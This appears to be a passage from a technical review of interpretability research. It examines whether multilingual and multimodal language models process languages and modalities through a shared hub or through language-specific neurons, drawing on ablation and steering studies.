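A value of 1 means that shared and exclusive neurons matter equally. In older models, such as Llama-1 7B and the Qwen1.5 series, removing shared neurons does about as much damage as removing exclusive ones. In the newer Qwen2.5 series, removing shared neurons raises perplexity far more in every language, often by several orders of magnitude. Removing random neurons has little effect.

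Perplexity grows exponentially with loss, so the orders of magnitude exaggerate the difference, but the newer models clearly depend heavily on a small set of neurons shared by all six languages.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that these neurons support abstract thought, but perplexity can't establish that. It would also rise sharply if the neurons did something basic that all text requires, such as keeping hidden states within their usual range. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* has the same limitation, since it also uses perplexity to compare removing a shared core with removing language-specific parameters, which does more selective damage. If a model had a hub, removing it should cause a collapse in every language, but so should removing any general machinery that the languages share. Stronger evidence for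 a hub would be an ablation that removes one concept in every language and leaves other concepts intact.

In another experiment, Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained only the exclusive neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, using general documents. The model's average score on school mathematics in five languages rose by 4.0 points, whereas training random neurons lowered it by 0.6. Improving the language-specific parts of the model would have this effect if the shared part could already do the mathematics. But "exclusive" neurons can serve several languages, so the improvement may not come from single-language neurons.

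### Grammatical concepts in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for damage to particular concepts, such as plural number, past tense and masculine gender, across 23 languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each concept in each language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from the model's hidden states at layer 16, the middle of the model. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer, estimated how strongly each of its features influenced each probe, and kept the 32 most influential features per probe.

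For some concepts, the Jaccard similarity between languages reaches 50%, which means that two languages with 32 features each share about 21. One feature is among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Different concepts overlap by only 13.9% on average, so most of these features are tied to particular concepts. The overlap is higher, at 40.6%, for masculine gender and singular number, which many languages express in a single word form, such as the French "il".

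Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features and tested the probes again. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was influential in at least two languages. When they removed all the multilingual features, the probes' average performance on Llama-3 fell to 61%, which they describe as close to chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter lowered it to 64%, so a small number of widely shared features accounted for most of the drop. They also removed the features influential in only one language, and concluded from the comparison that the probes depend crucially on the multilingual ones.

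These ablations damaged the probes' performance, but the model may not rely on the same features. Brinkmann and colleagues found that some features with a large effect on a probe had less effect on what the model wrote. The autoencoder may also favour shared features, because its training text was mostly English. It could easily lack features for distinctions that English doesn't make. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced Llama-3's hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept 93% of its predictive ability in English but only 81% in Chinese, by their measure. Some features specific to Chinese could be in the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

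To test the effect on the model's own output, they had it translate between English, French, German and Turkish, and set one multilingual feature to an unusually high or low value as it wrote. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and seldom affected other concepts. For some concepts, though, changing one feature often wasn't enough, and the extreme values sometimes produced nonsense.

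The results are good evidence of shared grammar. How much they support a semantic hub depends on the grammatical concept. Tense and number usually affect what a sentence means, but the grammatical gender of a word like "table" is mostly a matter of form.

### Neurons for concepts such as "earthquake"

The concept neurons that Riemenschneider and Frank traced through BLOOM's training are more closely tied to meaning, and any two languages end up sharing about a sixth of them. To see what such neurons do, they took the 500 that best predicted "earthquake" in Spanish text, set each to its median value on sentences containing the concept, and had BLOOM-560M generate text from an empty prompt.

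After 10,000 training steps, the model wrote about earthquakes in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, the same procedure produced English sentences about earthquakes in Japan. Across 200 concepts, with 100 texts for each, neurons found with Spanish text mostly led to Spanish output at the earlier stage and English output at the later one. By then, the neurons apparently represented the topic without making the model more likely to write in Spanish.

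The switch to English does not mean that the concept is stored in English. English is the most common language in BLOOM's training data, so it is a likely default when nothing in the prompt sets the language. Neurons found with Swahili text never made the model write in Swahili. The evidence that the text stays on topic is weaker than the evidence about its language, because the paper's main text gives only a few examples of it. In one, the "earthquake" neurons found with Chinese text make the model write a report of "no obvious risk to the city".

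This experiment shows that neurons found in one language can steer the model towards the same concept in another, but not that the model depends on them. To show that, Riemenschneider and Frank would have had to remove the Spanish "earthquake" neurons and test whether the model still understood the English word. Activating all 500 neurons together also doesn't show whether the five sixths that differ between two languages are spokes, backups or separate stores.

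### Culture neurons

Some neurons seem to carry content that matters in only one language. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke looked for neurons that respond to a culture rather than to its language. They collected 85.2 million tokens of material such as proverbs, survey answers, social norms and literature for six cultures, paired with English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They then calculated LAPE with cultures in place of languages and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores.

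Many of these neurons might only detect the language, so Namazifard and Galke excluded the ones that ordinary LAPE had selected for that language on Wikipedia text. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, and they call these "pure". In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a culture's pure neurons raised perplexity about 76.3% as much as removing all its culture neurons did. Removing the pure neurons had little effect on texts from the other cultures.

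The subtraction is too weak to establish Namazifard and Galke's conclusion that much of the models' cultural knowledge is largely independent of language processing. A neuron that just misses the 1% cut-off on Wikipedia counts as independent of language, even if it responds almost entirely to Danish. Wikipedia also contains little slang or dialogue, so a neuron that responds to colloquial Danish could easily be misclassified as a pure culture neuron.

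Even if these neurons hold cultural knowledge, they are not evidence of separate stores. Suppose a shared hub holds what the model knows about Danish Christmas customs. Removing that knowledge would make Danish texts about Christmas harder to predict but would not affect Persian poetry, because predicting the poetry doesn't depend on it. To find out whether the model can use the knowledge only in Danish, an experimenter would have to ask about Danish customs in English.

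### Facts with different neurons in different languages

Facts allow a cleaner comparison because the experimenter can ask for the same fact in several languages. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) did this in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* with multilingual BERT, an older model that fills in missing words and was trained on Wikipedia in 103 languages. For each fact the model got right, they found the 50 neurons whose activations at the missing word differed most from their average on other facts of the same type.

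For the sentence "William Pitt the Younger used to work in", followed by a blank, for example, English and German activate similar neurons, and so do Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs have distinct patterns. The average Jaccard similarity over all the languages and facts compared is 0.24, which means that two languages share about 19 of their 50 neurons. Two random sets would share less than one on average. English and Chinese score 0.21, though they have similar patterns for some facts, often ones whose answer is written the same way in both languages, such as "Google".

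Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba interpret similar activation patterns as a shared representation of the fact and different patterns as a separate copy in each language. But they recorded activations at the gap, where the model prepares the answer, so some of the differences may come from having to write different words. They also didn't remove any neurons. Their results therefore don't distinguish a separate copy of a fact from a separate output spoke.

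Their search for where the model learned each fact may be more useful. They searched each language's Wikipedia for passages that mention both the subject and the answer. If the model answers correctly in Albanian but the Albanian Wikipedia has no such passage, it may have learned the fact from another language. Many of these answers are easy to guess, such as the owner of Sega Sports R&D or the native language of someone with a Korean name. Excluding those leaves only a few facts in Albanian, Slovenian and Galician, such as that the programme "Crime & Punishment" originally aired on NBC. An ablation test for separate stores requires facts like these.

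### Neurons for the same fact in English and Chinese

In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that support a fact in both English and Chinese. They call these neurons "language-independent". Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba use the same phrase for nearly the opposite, facts that have separate neurons in each language.

They measured each neuron's contribution with integrated gradients. This method raises the neuron's activation in small steps, from a neutral baseline to its actual value, and adds up the effects on the probability of the correct answer. Chen, Cao and colleagues kept the neurons with high contributions in each language and took those that appeared in both sets. They then suppressed or amplified the neurons and calculated, for each operation,

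score = change in the probability of the fact / change in the probability of an unrelated fact

The table gives the sum of the two scores for multilingual BERT (m-BERT) and a multilingual GPT model (m-GPT). We would expect a sum of 2 if the edits affected the fact no more than they affected an unrelated fact.

| Neurons edited | English, m-BERT | English, m-GPT | Chinese, m-BERT | Chinese, m-GPT |
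|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both languages | 2.359 | 2.542 | 7.175 | 8.868 |
| Found in the other language | 2.139 | 2.400 | 2.292 | 2.350 |
| Found in each language, edited in turn | 3.800 | 4.285 | 4.092 | 3.654 |

For Chinese, editing the shared neurons has a strong and fairly specific effect. For English, it scores only slightly above 2, and editing the two languages' neurons in turn works considerably better. In all four cases, editing the neurons found in the other language affects the fact barely more than it affects an unrelated one, which would be surprising if the model stored each fact in one place. However, the score is a ratio, so a low score can mean that the edit had little effect on the fact or that it also had a large effect on the unrelated one.

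The shared neurons are mainly in the last one or two layers, which is late for a semantic hub. Some of them may help produce answers that look the same in both languages.

Chen, Cao and colleagues also found pairs of neurons where suppressing either one hardly affects the answer, but suppressing both makes it much less probable. These pairs exist in models trained on a single language too, so they are not just copies of a fact in two languages. They make any ablation of facts harder to interpret. If removing the neurons found in English leaves the German answer intact, the model may store a separate copy of the fact for German, or it may be using a backup neuron that both languages share.

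### Removing a fact in one language and asking for it in another

Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) test both predictions most directly, in *Alignment without Transfer*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of English and one other language (German, French, Arabic or Chinese). They chose facts that a model got right in both languages, leaving out answers like "Paris" that are spelled the same in both. For each fact, they used integrated gradients to find the 100 most important neurons in each language, removed one set at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell.

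To check whether the damage was specific to the fact, they also removed neurons that were important for a different fact. Their measure of sharing is

sharing = (damage from the other language's neurons − baseline) / (damage from the same language's neurons − baseline)

where each baseline is the damage from the corresponding neurons for a different fact. Suppose a German answer loses 9 nats when they remove the neurons found with the German question and 7 nats when they remove those found with the English question, and both baselines are 5 nats. The score is then (7 − 5) / (9 − 5) = 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that the English neurons matter as much as the German ones, and 0 would mean that they matter no more than neurons for some other fact.

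The scores lie between these extremes and depend on how much of the model's vocabulary belongs to the two languages. With a vocabulary built for 419 languages, the score is 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With one built only for the two languages, it is 0.56 for French and 0.33 for Arabic. The German score rises from 0.51 to 0.61 as the vocabulary covers fewer languages, but this is because the damage from ablating German neurons falls faster than the damage from ablating English ones. The Chinese score shows little consistent change. French and German, which use Latin script, share more with English than Arabic and Chinese do, but with only two languages in each group, script may not be the reason.

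Removing the neurons for a different fact, which serves as the baseline, lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by 3 to 7 nats, making that answer 20 to 1,100 times less probable, whereas removing 100 random neurons lowers it by less than 0.02 nats. Much of the damage therefore comes from removing neurons that help the model recall facts in general. Without this baseline, von Rad and colleagues would have greatly overestimated how much of each fact the languages share.

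Removing the English neurons for a fact consistently harms the answer in the other language more than the baseline does, so the two languages can't store facts wholly separately. But removing the other language's own neurons for the fact usually does considerably more harm, which we wouldn't expect if a hub held the fact and only general-purpose spokes connected it to each language.

A spoke can explain the loss of a script more easily than the loss of a fact in only one language. An input spoke for German should help with all German questions, so the baseline should account for most of its effect. But some spokes may contain neurons that recognise the German words in one question, or that help write "Deutschland", and these would matter for that fact and few others. They would lower the sharing score even if the model stored the fact only once. Excluding answers that are spelled the same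 across languages makes this more likely, because the model then always has to write a different word in each language. A better baseline would use neurons for a different fact with the same answer, such as which country has Berlin as its capital.

The models could also have learned each fact twice, since their training data included plenty of text in both languages. Two partly separate copies in a small bilingual model would not show that a larger model has a separate copy for each of a hundred languages. Von Rad and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and all their models were the same size.

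Von Rad and colleagues also found that more sharing did not help the models learn. With a vocabulary built for fewer languages, the hidden states of translations became similar earlier in the model. In the English-German models, the first layer at which at least 90% of sentences were closest to their own translation moved from layer 13 to layer 10. To test whether one language helped with another, they compared each bilingual model with a model trained on the same amount of text in one of its languages alone. Adding English helped French, made little difference to German and harmed Arabic and Chinese, whichever vocabulary the models used. On average, changing the vocabulary shifted this effect by less than half a percentage point.

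## Steering experiments and the movement of hidden states between languages

In a steering experiment, researchers set neurons' activations to chosen values, instead of removing the neurons, and see how the model's output changes. If a language's neurons only turn shared meanings into words of that language, raising their activations should change the language of an answer but not its content. The content should change too if the neurons store that language's meanings separately.

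### Raising a language's neurons

Llama-2 sometimes answers in a different language from the question, for example in English when the question is in Chinese. Tang and colleagues tried to correct this in the largest Llama-2 model by raising the activation of the neurons for the question's language to their average in that language. GPT-4 again scored the content of the answers.

| | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
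|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language, unsteered | 87% | 73% | 81% | 60% | 40% | 79% |
| Right language, steered | 99% | 90% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Content score, unsteered | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Content score, steered | 4.57 | 4.35 | 4.02 | 3.57 | 4.28 | 2.91 |

The largest change is in Indonesian, where more than half of the answers must have changed language, yet the content score rose by only 0.12 points. The unsteered model could evidently understand the questions and write Indonesian, and steering determined which language it used.

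Setting a neuron to a fixed value erases its response to the current text. Gurgurov and colleagues instead added the average activation for the target language to the existing activation and set the neurons for the question's language to zero, a method they call language arithmetic. They asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages and tried to force answers in a chosen language. The table shows how often they succeeded when they changed the 5% most selective neurons.

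| Change to the target language's neurons | No other change | Question language's neurons also set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Add their average activation | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replace with their average activation | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Add the difference from the other languages' average | 37.5% | 51.2% |

Zeroing the question language's neurons raises the success rate by 10 to 14 points regardless of method, so these neurons apparently also push the model to answer in the language of the question. Steering worked best towards languages that are common in training data. Any output in the right language counts as a success, even if it doesn't answer the question.

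### Amplification as a substitute for an instruction

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, used stronger steering. They set each neuron to its highest average activation on any sentence in the target language. For unfinished sentences such as "Dublin is the capital city of", they calculated

gap = log P(answer in the target language) − log P(answer in the sentence's own language)

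The steering score is the share of sentences for which the intervention increases this gap. The average is above 90%, but even a tiny increase counts, so the model may often still rank the original answer higher.

Their translation test is more informative. They had models translate from English with two kinds of prompt, one that named the target language and one that asked only for a translation "into the target language". The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

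| Target language | Prompt | Unsteered | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | names French | 27.2 | 27.1 |
| French | doesn't name it | 13.8 | 28.2 |
| Indonesian | names Indonesian | 21.3 | 23.4 |
| Indonesian | doesn't name it | 1.1 | 25.0 |

For these two languages, amplifying the neurons works about as well as naming the language. Doing both adds little or nothing, which suggests that the neurons supply much the same information as the instruction. Amplification does not always work this well. In Gemma 2 9B, it raises the Indonesian score for the vaguer prompt only from 0.29 to 0.50.

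Rahmanisa and colleagues also tested six models on regional knowledge and commonsense reasoning. Amplifying the neurons for the language of the test changed average accuracy only slightly, by between −0.8 and +1.3 points. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 7.2 points on the two commonsense tests but made little difference on the knowledge test. Pushing a model towards the wrong language can therefore interfere with its reasoning.

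Amplifying language-selective neurons in Gemma 2 2B one layer at a time steered the model most effectively at layer 19 of 26 and least effectively at layer 10, and it often failed completely in the middle layers. A semantic space shared across languages in those layers would explain this, but so would a lack of language-selective neurons there to amplify.

### Turning English on and off

When Rahmanisa and colleagues set the English neurons to zero on Indonesian sentences, the gap paradoxically moved towards the English answer in 84% to 100% of cases. This is probably because inactive neurons in these models often have slightly negative activations, so setting them to zero raises them. When the researchers instead used a low value from each neuron's own range, the figure fell to between 5% and 34%. Zeroing a language's neurons on text in another language may therefore activate them slightly,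 which makes the off-diagonal cells of a damage matrix harder to interpret.

Negative activations also matter for steering away from English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports an experiment that switched the output of Llama-3.1-8B between English and six other languages. The researchers set the source language's neurons to their average activation in the other languages, and the target language's neurons to their average in the target language. They compared several sets of English neurons, separating those with positive average activations on English text from those with negative ones.

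| English neurons changed | Output switches from English | Output switches to English |
|---|---|---|
| 61 selected by LAPE | 1% | 97% |
| 68 with positive averages | 15% | 96% |
| All with negative averages | 75% | 71% |
| 68 most selective with negative averages | 76% | 43% |

Changing the English neurons that LAPE identifies can move a model into English but not out of it. Moving it out requires changing neurons whose activation is unusually low on English text. These neurons may signal that the text is *not* English, as we would expect if English is the default and needs no marker.

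### Moving the whole hidden state

Steering doesn't have to target individual neurons. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares several ways to control the output language, using 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages. A classifier identifies the language of each answer, and a language model judges its relevance. The score is the harmonic mean of the two results, so an irrelevant answer scores badly even if it is in the right language.

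One of the simplest methods scores highest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at 84.5 out of 100. It subtracts the source language's average hidden state from the target language's, scales the difference to a chosen length and adds it to the hidden state at one layer. Steering LAPE's neurons scores 80.1. Asking for the target language in the prompt scores about 67, largely because the model sometimes doesn't follow the instruction. In one example, it answers a Russian question in Russian despite an instruction to respond in English.

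The success of a single vector is good evidence for a shared space. In the made-up example from the start, adding (0, −4, 0) turns the English sentence (10, 2, 1) into its Chinese translation (10, −2, 1), and also translates the sentence with the opposite meaning. One vector works for both sentences because the two languages arrange meanings in the same way. If each language had its own arrangement, one vector could not convert every sentence, and the answers should lose their relevance.

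Strong steering in the early layers makes answers incoherent, but equally strong steering in the late layers leaves their relevance largely intact. By that stage, the model can apparently change language without losing the content of its answer.

The method fails for some languages. It scores 15.6 for Maltese, while a simple English instruction scores 68.7. The model can evidently write Maltese, so the average difference between hidden states must miss something required to switch languages.

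### Attempts to improve transfer between languages

If changing language-selective neurons controls a model's output so well, it might also help the model apply what it learned in English to other languages. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained the models on English examples of two tasks, then tested them in other languages while setting the target language's neurons to various fixed values. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it answers questions with words from a passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 with neurons selected by LAPE.

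| Test and language | No change | Set to average | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 32 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 23 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 33 |

None of the changes consistently improved performance. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons serve several functions, so fixing their values destroys information the task requires. Setting the neurons to zero lowered XQuAD scores by 9 to 23 points for Llama and 16 to 33 for Mistral Nemo, so the paper's conclusion that this does not significantly reduce task performance holds for XNLI but not for XQuAD. XNLI only requires a choice between three labels, so the difference between the tasks resembles the earlier contrast between multiple-choice tests and text prediction, assuming the model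 writes its XQuAD answers word by word.

An output spoke would therefore explain why XNLI performance did not improve, because the model does not have to write Hindi to choose a label. An input spoke could also explain it, because converting Hindi words into a shared representation requires different activations for different words, and a fixed average can at most indicate that the text is Hindi. The experiment doesn't show whether a better input spoke would improve transfer.

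The scores in the first column fit poorly with separate stores of knowledge for each language, although separate stores would also make these interventions useless. A constant activation cannot copy knowledge from one store to another. Llama learned the XNLI task from English examples alone and still got 70% to 80% right in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. Guessing would give about 33%, so what it learned in English was clearly available in those languages before anyone changed a neuron.

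Mondal and colleagues also fine-tuned the selective neurons instead of fixing their values. Accuracy in Vietnamese was about 80% whether they trained the English neurons, the Vietnamese neurons or both, and training random neurons gave similar results. This is a weak test of the Vietnamese neurons because the training examples were in English, and neurons that hardly respond to English have little opportunity to learn from it.

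Gurgurov and colleagues got more encouraging results with language arithmetic, including improvements of up to 10% in translation. They attribute the difference to testing a wider range of languages, intervening more gently and not training the models on the tasks first. Part of the benefit may also come from making the model write in the right language, since translation and question answering improved more consistently than multiple-choice reading and inference. Performance in Hindi and Urdu improved when the researchers activated the neurons of almost any language, which is hard to explain by better knowledge of Hindi or Urdu.

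Selective neurons contribute something to comprehension. In the distribution-based study, replacing the activations of a language's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with their average in other languages lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice reading test by 4.9 points in that language, about 22% of the model's advantage over guessing. Other languages were almost unaffected on average. In a control experiment on text prediction, shifting other neurons by the same number of standard deviations did only about 1% as much damage. The model therefore seems to use these neurons when it reads a language, but ordinary text in that language already activates them, so raising their activations further adds little.

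### The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis

Steering experiments show that some neurons can change the output language, but they don't show how a sentence reaches the shared space. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* attributes this movement to the input neurons that Tezuka and Inoue removed in their ablation experiments. They selected these neurons and the corresponding output neurons in three steps.

They began by finding the centre of each language at every layer, which is the average hidden state at the last token of many sentences. To find the centre of the shared space, they took pairs of English sentences and translations, averaged the two hidden states in each pair, and then averaged the results. This amounts to

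shared centre = (centre of English + centre of language L) / 2

Next, they measured how far each neuron moves a sentence towards a chosen centre. Let x be the hidden state just before the feed-forward network processes it, and let αv be the neuron's contribution, its activation multiplied by its fixed vector. Then

score = average over sentences of [cos(x + αv, centre) − cos(x, centre)]

A positive score means that the neuron brings sentences closer to the centre.

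Finally, they ranked the neurons by this score, using the shared centre as the target for input neurons and the centre of the sentence's own language as the target for output neurons.

Tezuka and Inoue define the shared centre for each language as the point halfway between that language and English. Each language therefore has a different centre, and moving Japanese towards its centre always means moving it towards English. This definition assumes much of what supporters of the hypothesis need to show. Tezuka and Inoue justify it with earlier evidence that middle layers are close to English, but a model whose shared space was equally far from every language would need a different definition.

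The score also measures language better than meaning. In the made-up example, opposite meanings cancel out, so the centre of English is (10, 2, 0), the centre of Chinese is (10, −2, 0) and the shared centre is (10, 0, 0). A neuron that moves the Chinese sentence from (10, −2, 1) to (10, −1, 1) weakens the sentence's language marker and scores 0.014. A neuron that moves it to (10, −2, 2) strengthens its meaning and scores −0.014. The method would therefore select a neuron that removes information about language and reject one that adds information about meaning.

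Tezuka and Inoue's comparison of neighbours is better evidence about meaning. For each English sentence, they found the other English sentences with the most similar hidden states. They did the same for its translation among sentences in the other language, then counted how many neighbours the two lists had in common. The overlap peaks in the middle layers. It depends on whether the two languages arrange sentences in a similar way, not on where the shared centre is or how far apart the languages lie.

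### Removing the input neurons

Switching off the top 1,000 input neurons (0.2% of the total) sharply reduces both this overlap between neighbours and the extra similarity between translations. Switching off random neurons from the same layers has almost no effect. The selected neurons are therefore necessary for the shared arrangement, even though the score used to select them mostly concerns language.

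The table compares the drop in Llama-3's score on factual questions, reported earlier, with the drop in two other models.

| Model | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

Tezuka and Inoue conclude that the input neurons are essential for reasoning. In Llama-3, though, the damage looks more like a general breakdown than a failure to enter the shared space. The model's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exam questions fell from 20% in Japanese, 21% in Korean and 27% in French to exactly zero in all three. Random guessing would do better, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. In open-ended writing, it produced gibberish.

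Llama-3's hidden states show the same problem. At layer 20, the average hidden state for each language had a cosine similarity between −0.15 and 0.06 with its original value, so it pointed in an entirely different direction. In Mistral and Aya Expanse, the similarity stayed above 0.8. These two models are better evidence for the hypothesis because they mostly remained able to write and their exam scores fell without collapsing. Aya Expanse's score in Japanese, for example, fell from 26% to 17%.

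### Selectivity and distance from English

Tezuka and Inoue's evidence that the input neurons are mostly not language-selective comes from the correlation ratio, the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that depends on whether the text is in a given language. They treat anything above 0.1 as a meaningful correlation. These are the averages for Llama-3:

| Neurons | Japanese | Korean | Dutch | Italian |
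|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, top 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Output, top 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Input, top 10 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Output, top 10 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Tezuka and Inoue think that a neuron becomes language-selective when it has to move hidden states in a direction that only one language needs. Input neurons move hidden states roughly towards English, so languages can share them, but output neurons have to move them in a different direction for each language. This would explain why newer models have so many more selective neurons in their late layers, and why changing those neurons affects what a model writes more than what it understands. It would also mean that methods like LAPE miss most of the input spoke. Tezuka and Inoue suggest that Japanese is an exception because its hidden states start so far from English, but Korean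 also starts far away and its input neurons are hardly selective.

Tezuka and Inoue plotted hidden states along the two directions in which the states vary most, and found that Japanese and Korean never fully converge with English, even in the middle layers. Like the language clusters that Martins and Dunn found, this is evidence only against a shared space that contains no information about language. The overlap between neighbours also peaks in the middle layers for Japanese and Korean, so their hidden states appear to be arranged much like those for English, but in a different location.

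The order of the losses in the factual test is harder to explain. Dutch and Italian lose the most in all three models, which already looked odd in Llama-3. Without the input neurons, Dutch and Italian translations kept more of their extra similarity to English than Japanese and Korean translations did, yet answers in Dutch and Italian got much worse.

The removed neurons may do more than convert input. Dutch and Italian may rely heavily on components that also process English, while Japanese and Korean use more of their own. Removing shared components would then hurt Dutch and Italian most, even if their hidden states stayed close to English. The questions may also differ in difficulty between languages, because each language's results include only questions the model could already answer in that language.

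Testing the damaged models on English questions would help decide between these explanations, but Tezuka and Inoue tested only other languages. Removing an input spoke that carries sentences towards English should have little effect on English answers. If those answers deteriorated as much as the Dutch and Italian ones, the removed neurons would be part of the machinery that all these languages share.

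## Neurons selective for images or sound

Dutch and Japanese sentences both enter a language model as tokens from its vocabulary. Images and sound usually enter through extra components that text does not use, so a multimodal model has some modality-selective parts by design. The open question is whether the language model that receives their output also represents images, sound and text separately.

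### Encoder, adapter and language model

Most multimodal models have three parts. An encoder turns an image or a recording into a series of vectors. An adapter, often a very small network, converts these into vectors like those the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes them together with the user's question and produces a text answer. Qwen2-Audio, for example, uses the encoder from the speech recogniser Whisper, a single linear layer as the adapter, and the language model Qwen2-7B.

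The image encoder and adapter are an input spoke, so removing the encoder would leave a model unable to process images without affecting its work on text, whether or not the model has a hub. Evidence about a hub has to come from experiments on the language model itself.

These models also write only text, so they have no output spoke for images. Only two of the toy case's four tasks remain, image to text and text to text. A model that fails the first and passes the second may have lost either an input spoke or a separate store of visual knowledge, and the damage matrix has no other column that could be used to distinguish the two.

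### Early work on multimodal neurons

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) studied CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character. But the neuron is in CLIP's image encoder, so even the word reaches it as a picture of letters. The neuron links different appearances of one concept within a single input modality.

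Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked inside GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. A single linear layer connected GPT-J to an image encoder trained without any text. The layer learned to make GPT-J caption images while GPT-J's own weights stayed fixed.

Schwettmann and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries nearest to the linear layer's outputs and found that the words matched the image no better than words found with random vectors. The translation from image to language must therefore happen inside GPT-J, not in the linear layer. One neuron in layer 14 responds to horses in pictures and makes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies" more probable.

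To find such neurons, they multiplied each neuron's activation by its estimated effect on the score of the first noun in the caption. Switching off the 6,400 top-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, made that noun 80% less probable on average. Switching off 6,400 random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

GPT-J was trained only on text, so it must reuse text components to describe images, which is good evidence for a partly shared mechanism. The size of the drop is weaker evidence, because the selection favoured neurons that promote the noun. The experiment also tested only captions, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons matter when GPT-J reads the word "horse".

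GPT-J's weights did not change after it was trained on text, so even a neuron that is far more active on image patches than on words can't have specialised in images.

### MINER and the removal of highly active neurons

In *MINER*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) looked for modality-specific neurons in Qwen2-VL, which takes text, images and video, and in Qwen2-Audio. They sorted the tokens of each input by modality, putting separators and placeholders in a separate group. For each group, they scored every neuron on up to five measures: how often its activation was above zero, its mean and maximum activation, and two averages weighted by attention. They added the scores over many examples and kept the highest-scoring neurons, about 2% of the total.

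A neuron's score for one modality does not depend on its activity in the others. A neuron that is highly active in every modality can therefore be labeled "modality-specific", even for several modalities at once, which makes the label misleading.

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues switched off the neurons for all modalities together. Qwen2-VL's average score fell from 0.56 to as low as 0.24, depending on the data used to select the neurons, while switching off a random 2% of neurons had no effect. The table shows the results for Qwen2-Audio on MMLU, on transcribing speech (LibriSpeech) and on identifying vocal sounds other than speech (VocalSound).

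| Data used to select the neurons | MMLU | LibriSpeech | VocalSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| MMLU | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| LibriSpeech | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| VocalSound | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.19 |

Disabling neurons selected with written exam questions damaged speech recognition more than disabling neurons selected with speech. Disabling neurons selected with speech or other sounds reduced the score on written questions almost to zero, far below chance. In the language experiments, by contrast, disabling neurons selected for a language mainly damaged performance in that language.

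The effect of removing neurons also depends heavily on the measure and rule used to select them. In a comparison of these methods, the model's score after removal ranged from 0.17 to 0.90, and most versions left it above 0.80. Removing random neurons left it at about 0.90.

A few very active neurons could be responsible for much of the damage. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ranked the neurons of LLaVA-1.5, an image-and-text model, by the size of their activations. Switching off five of them in the language model raised perplexity more than 2,000-fold, and the model stopped describing pictures of any of the ten kinds of object tested. InstructBLIP, which has a more complex adapter, collapsed only after between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons were removed. Damage to the vision components only weakened visual understanding.

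Armstrong and colleagues excluded the most active neurons for this reason. MINER gives these neurons higher scores, so the sets it selects may well include some that are necessary for processing any input.

The same problem affects evidence for shared neurons. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) reports that removing neurons shared by text-only and vision-language models reduced three vision-language models' multi-step reasoning scores to zero, while removing random neurons caused a moderate drop. The models needed the shared neurons, but a general breakdown would also reduce the scores to zero.

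### Different kinds of image

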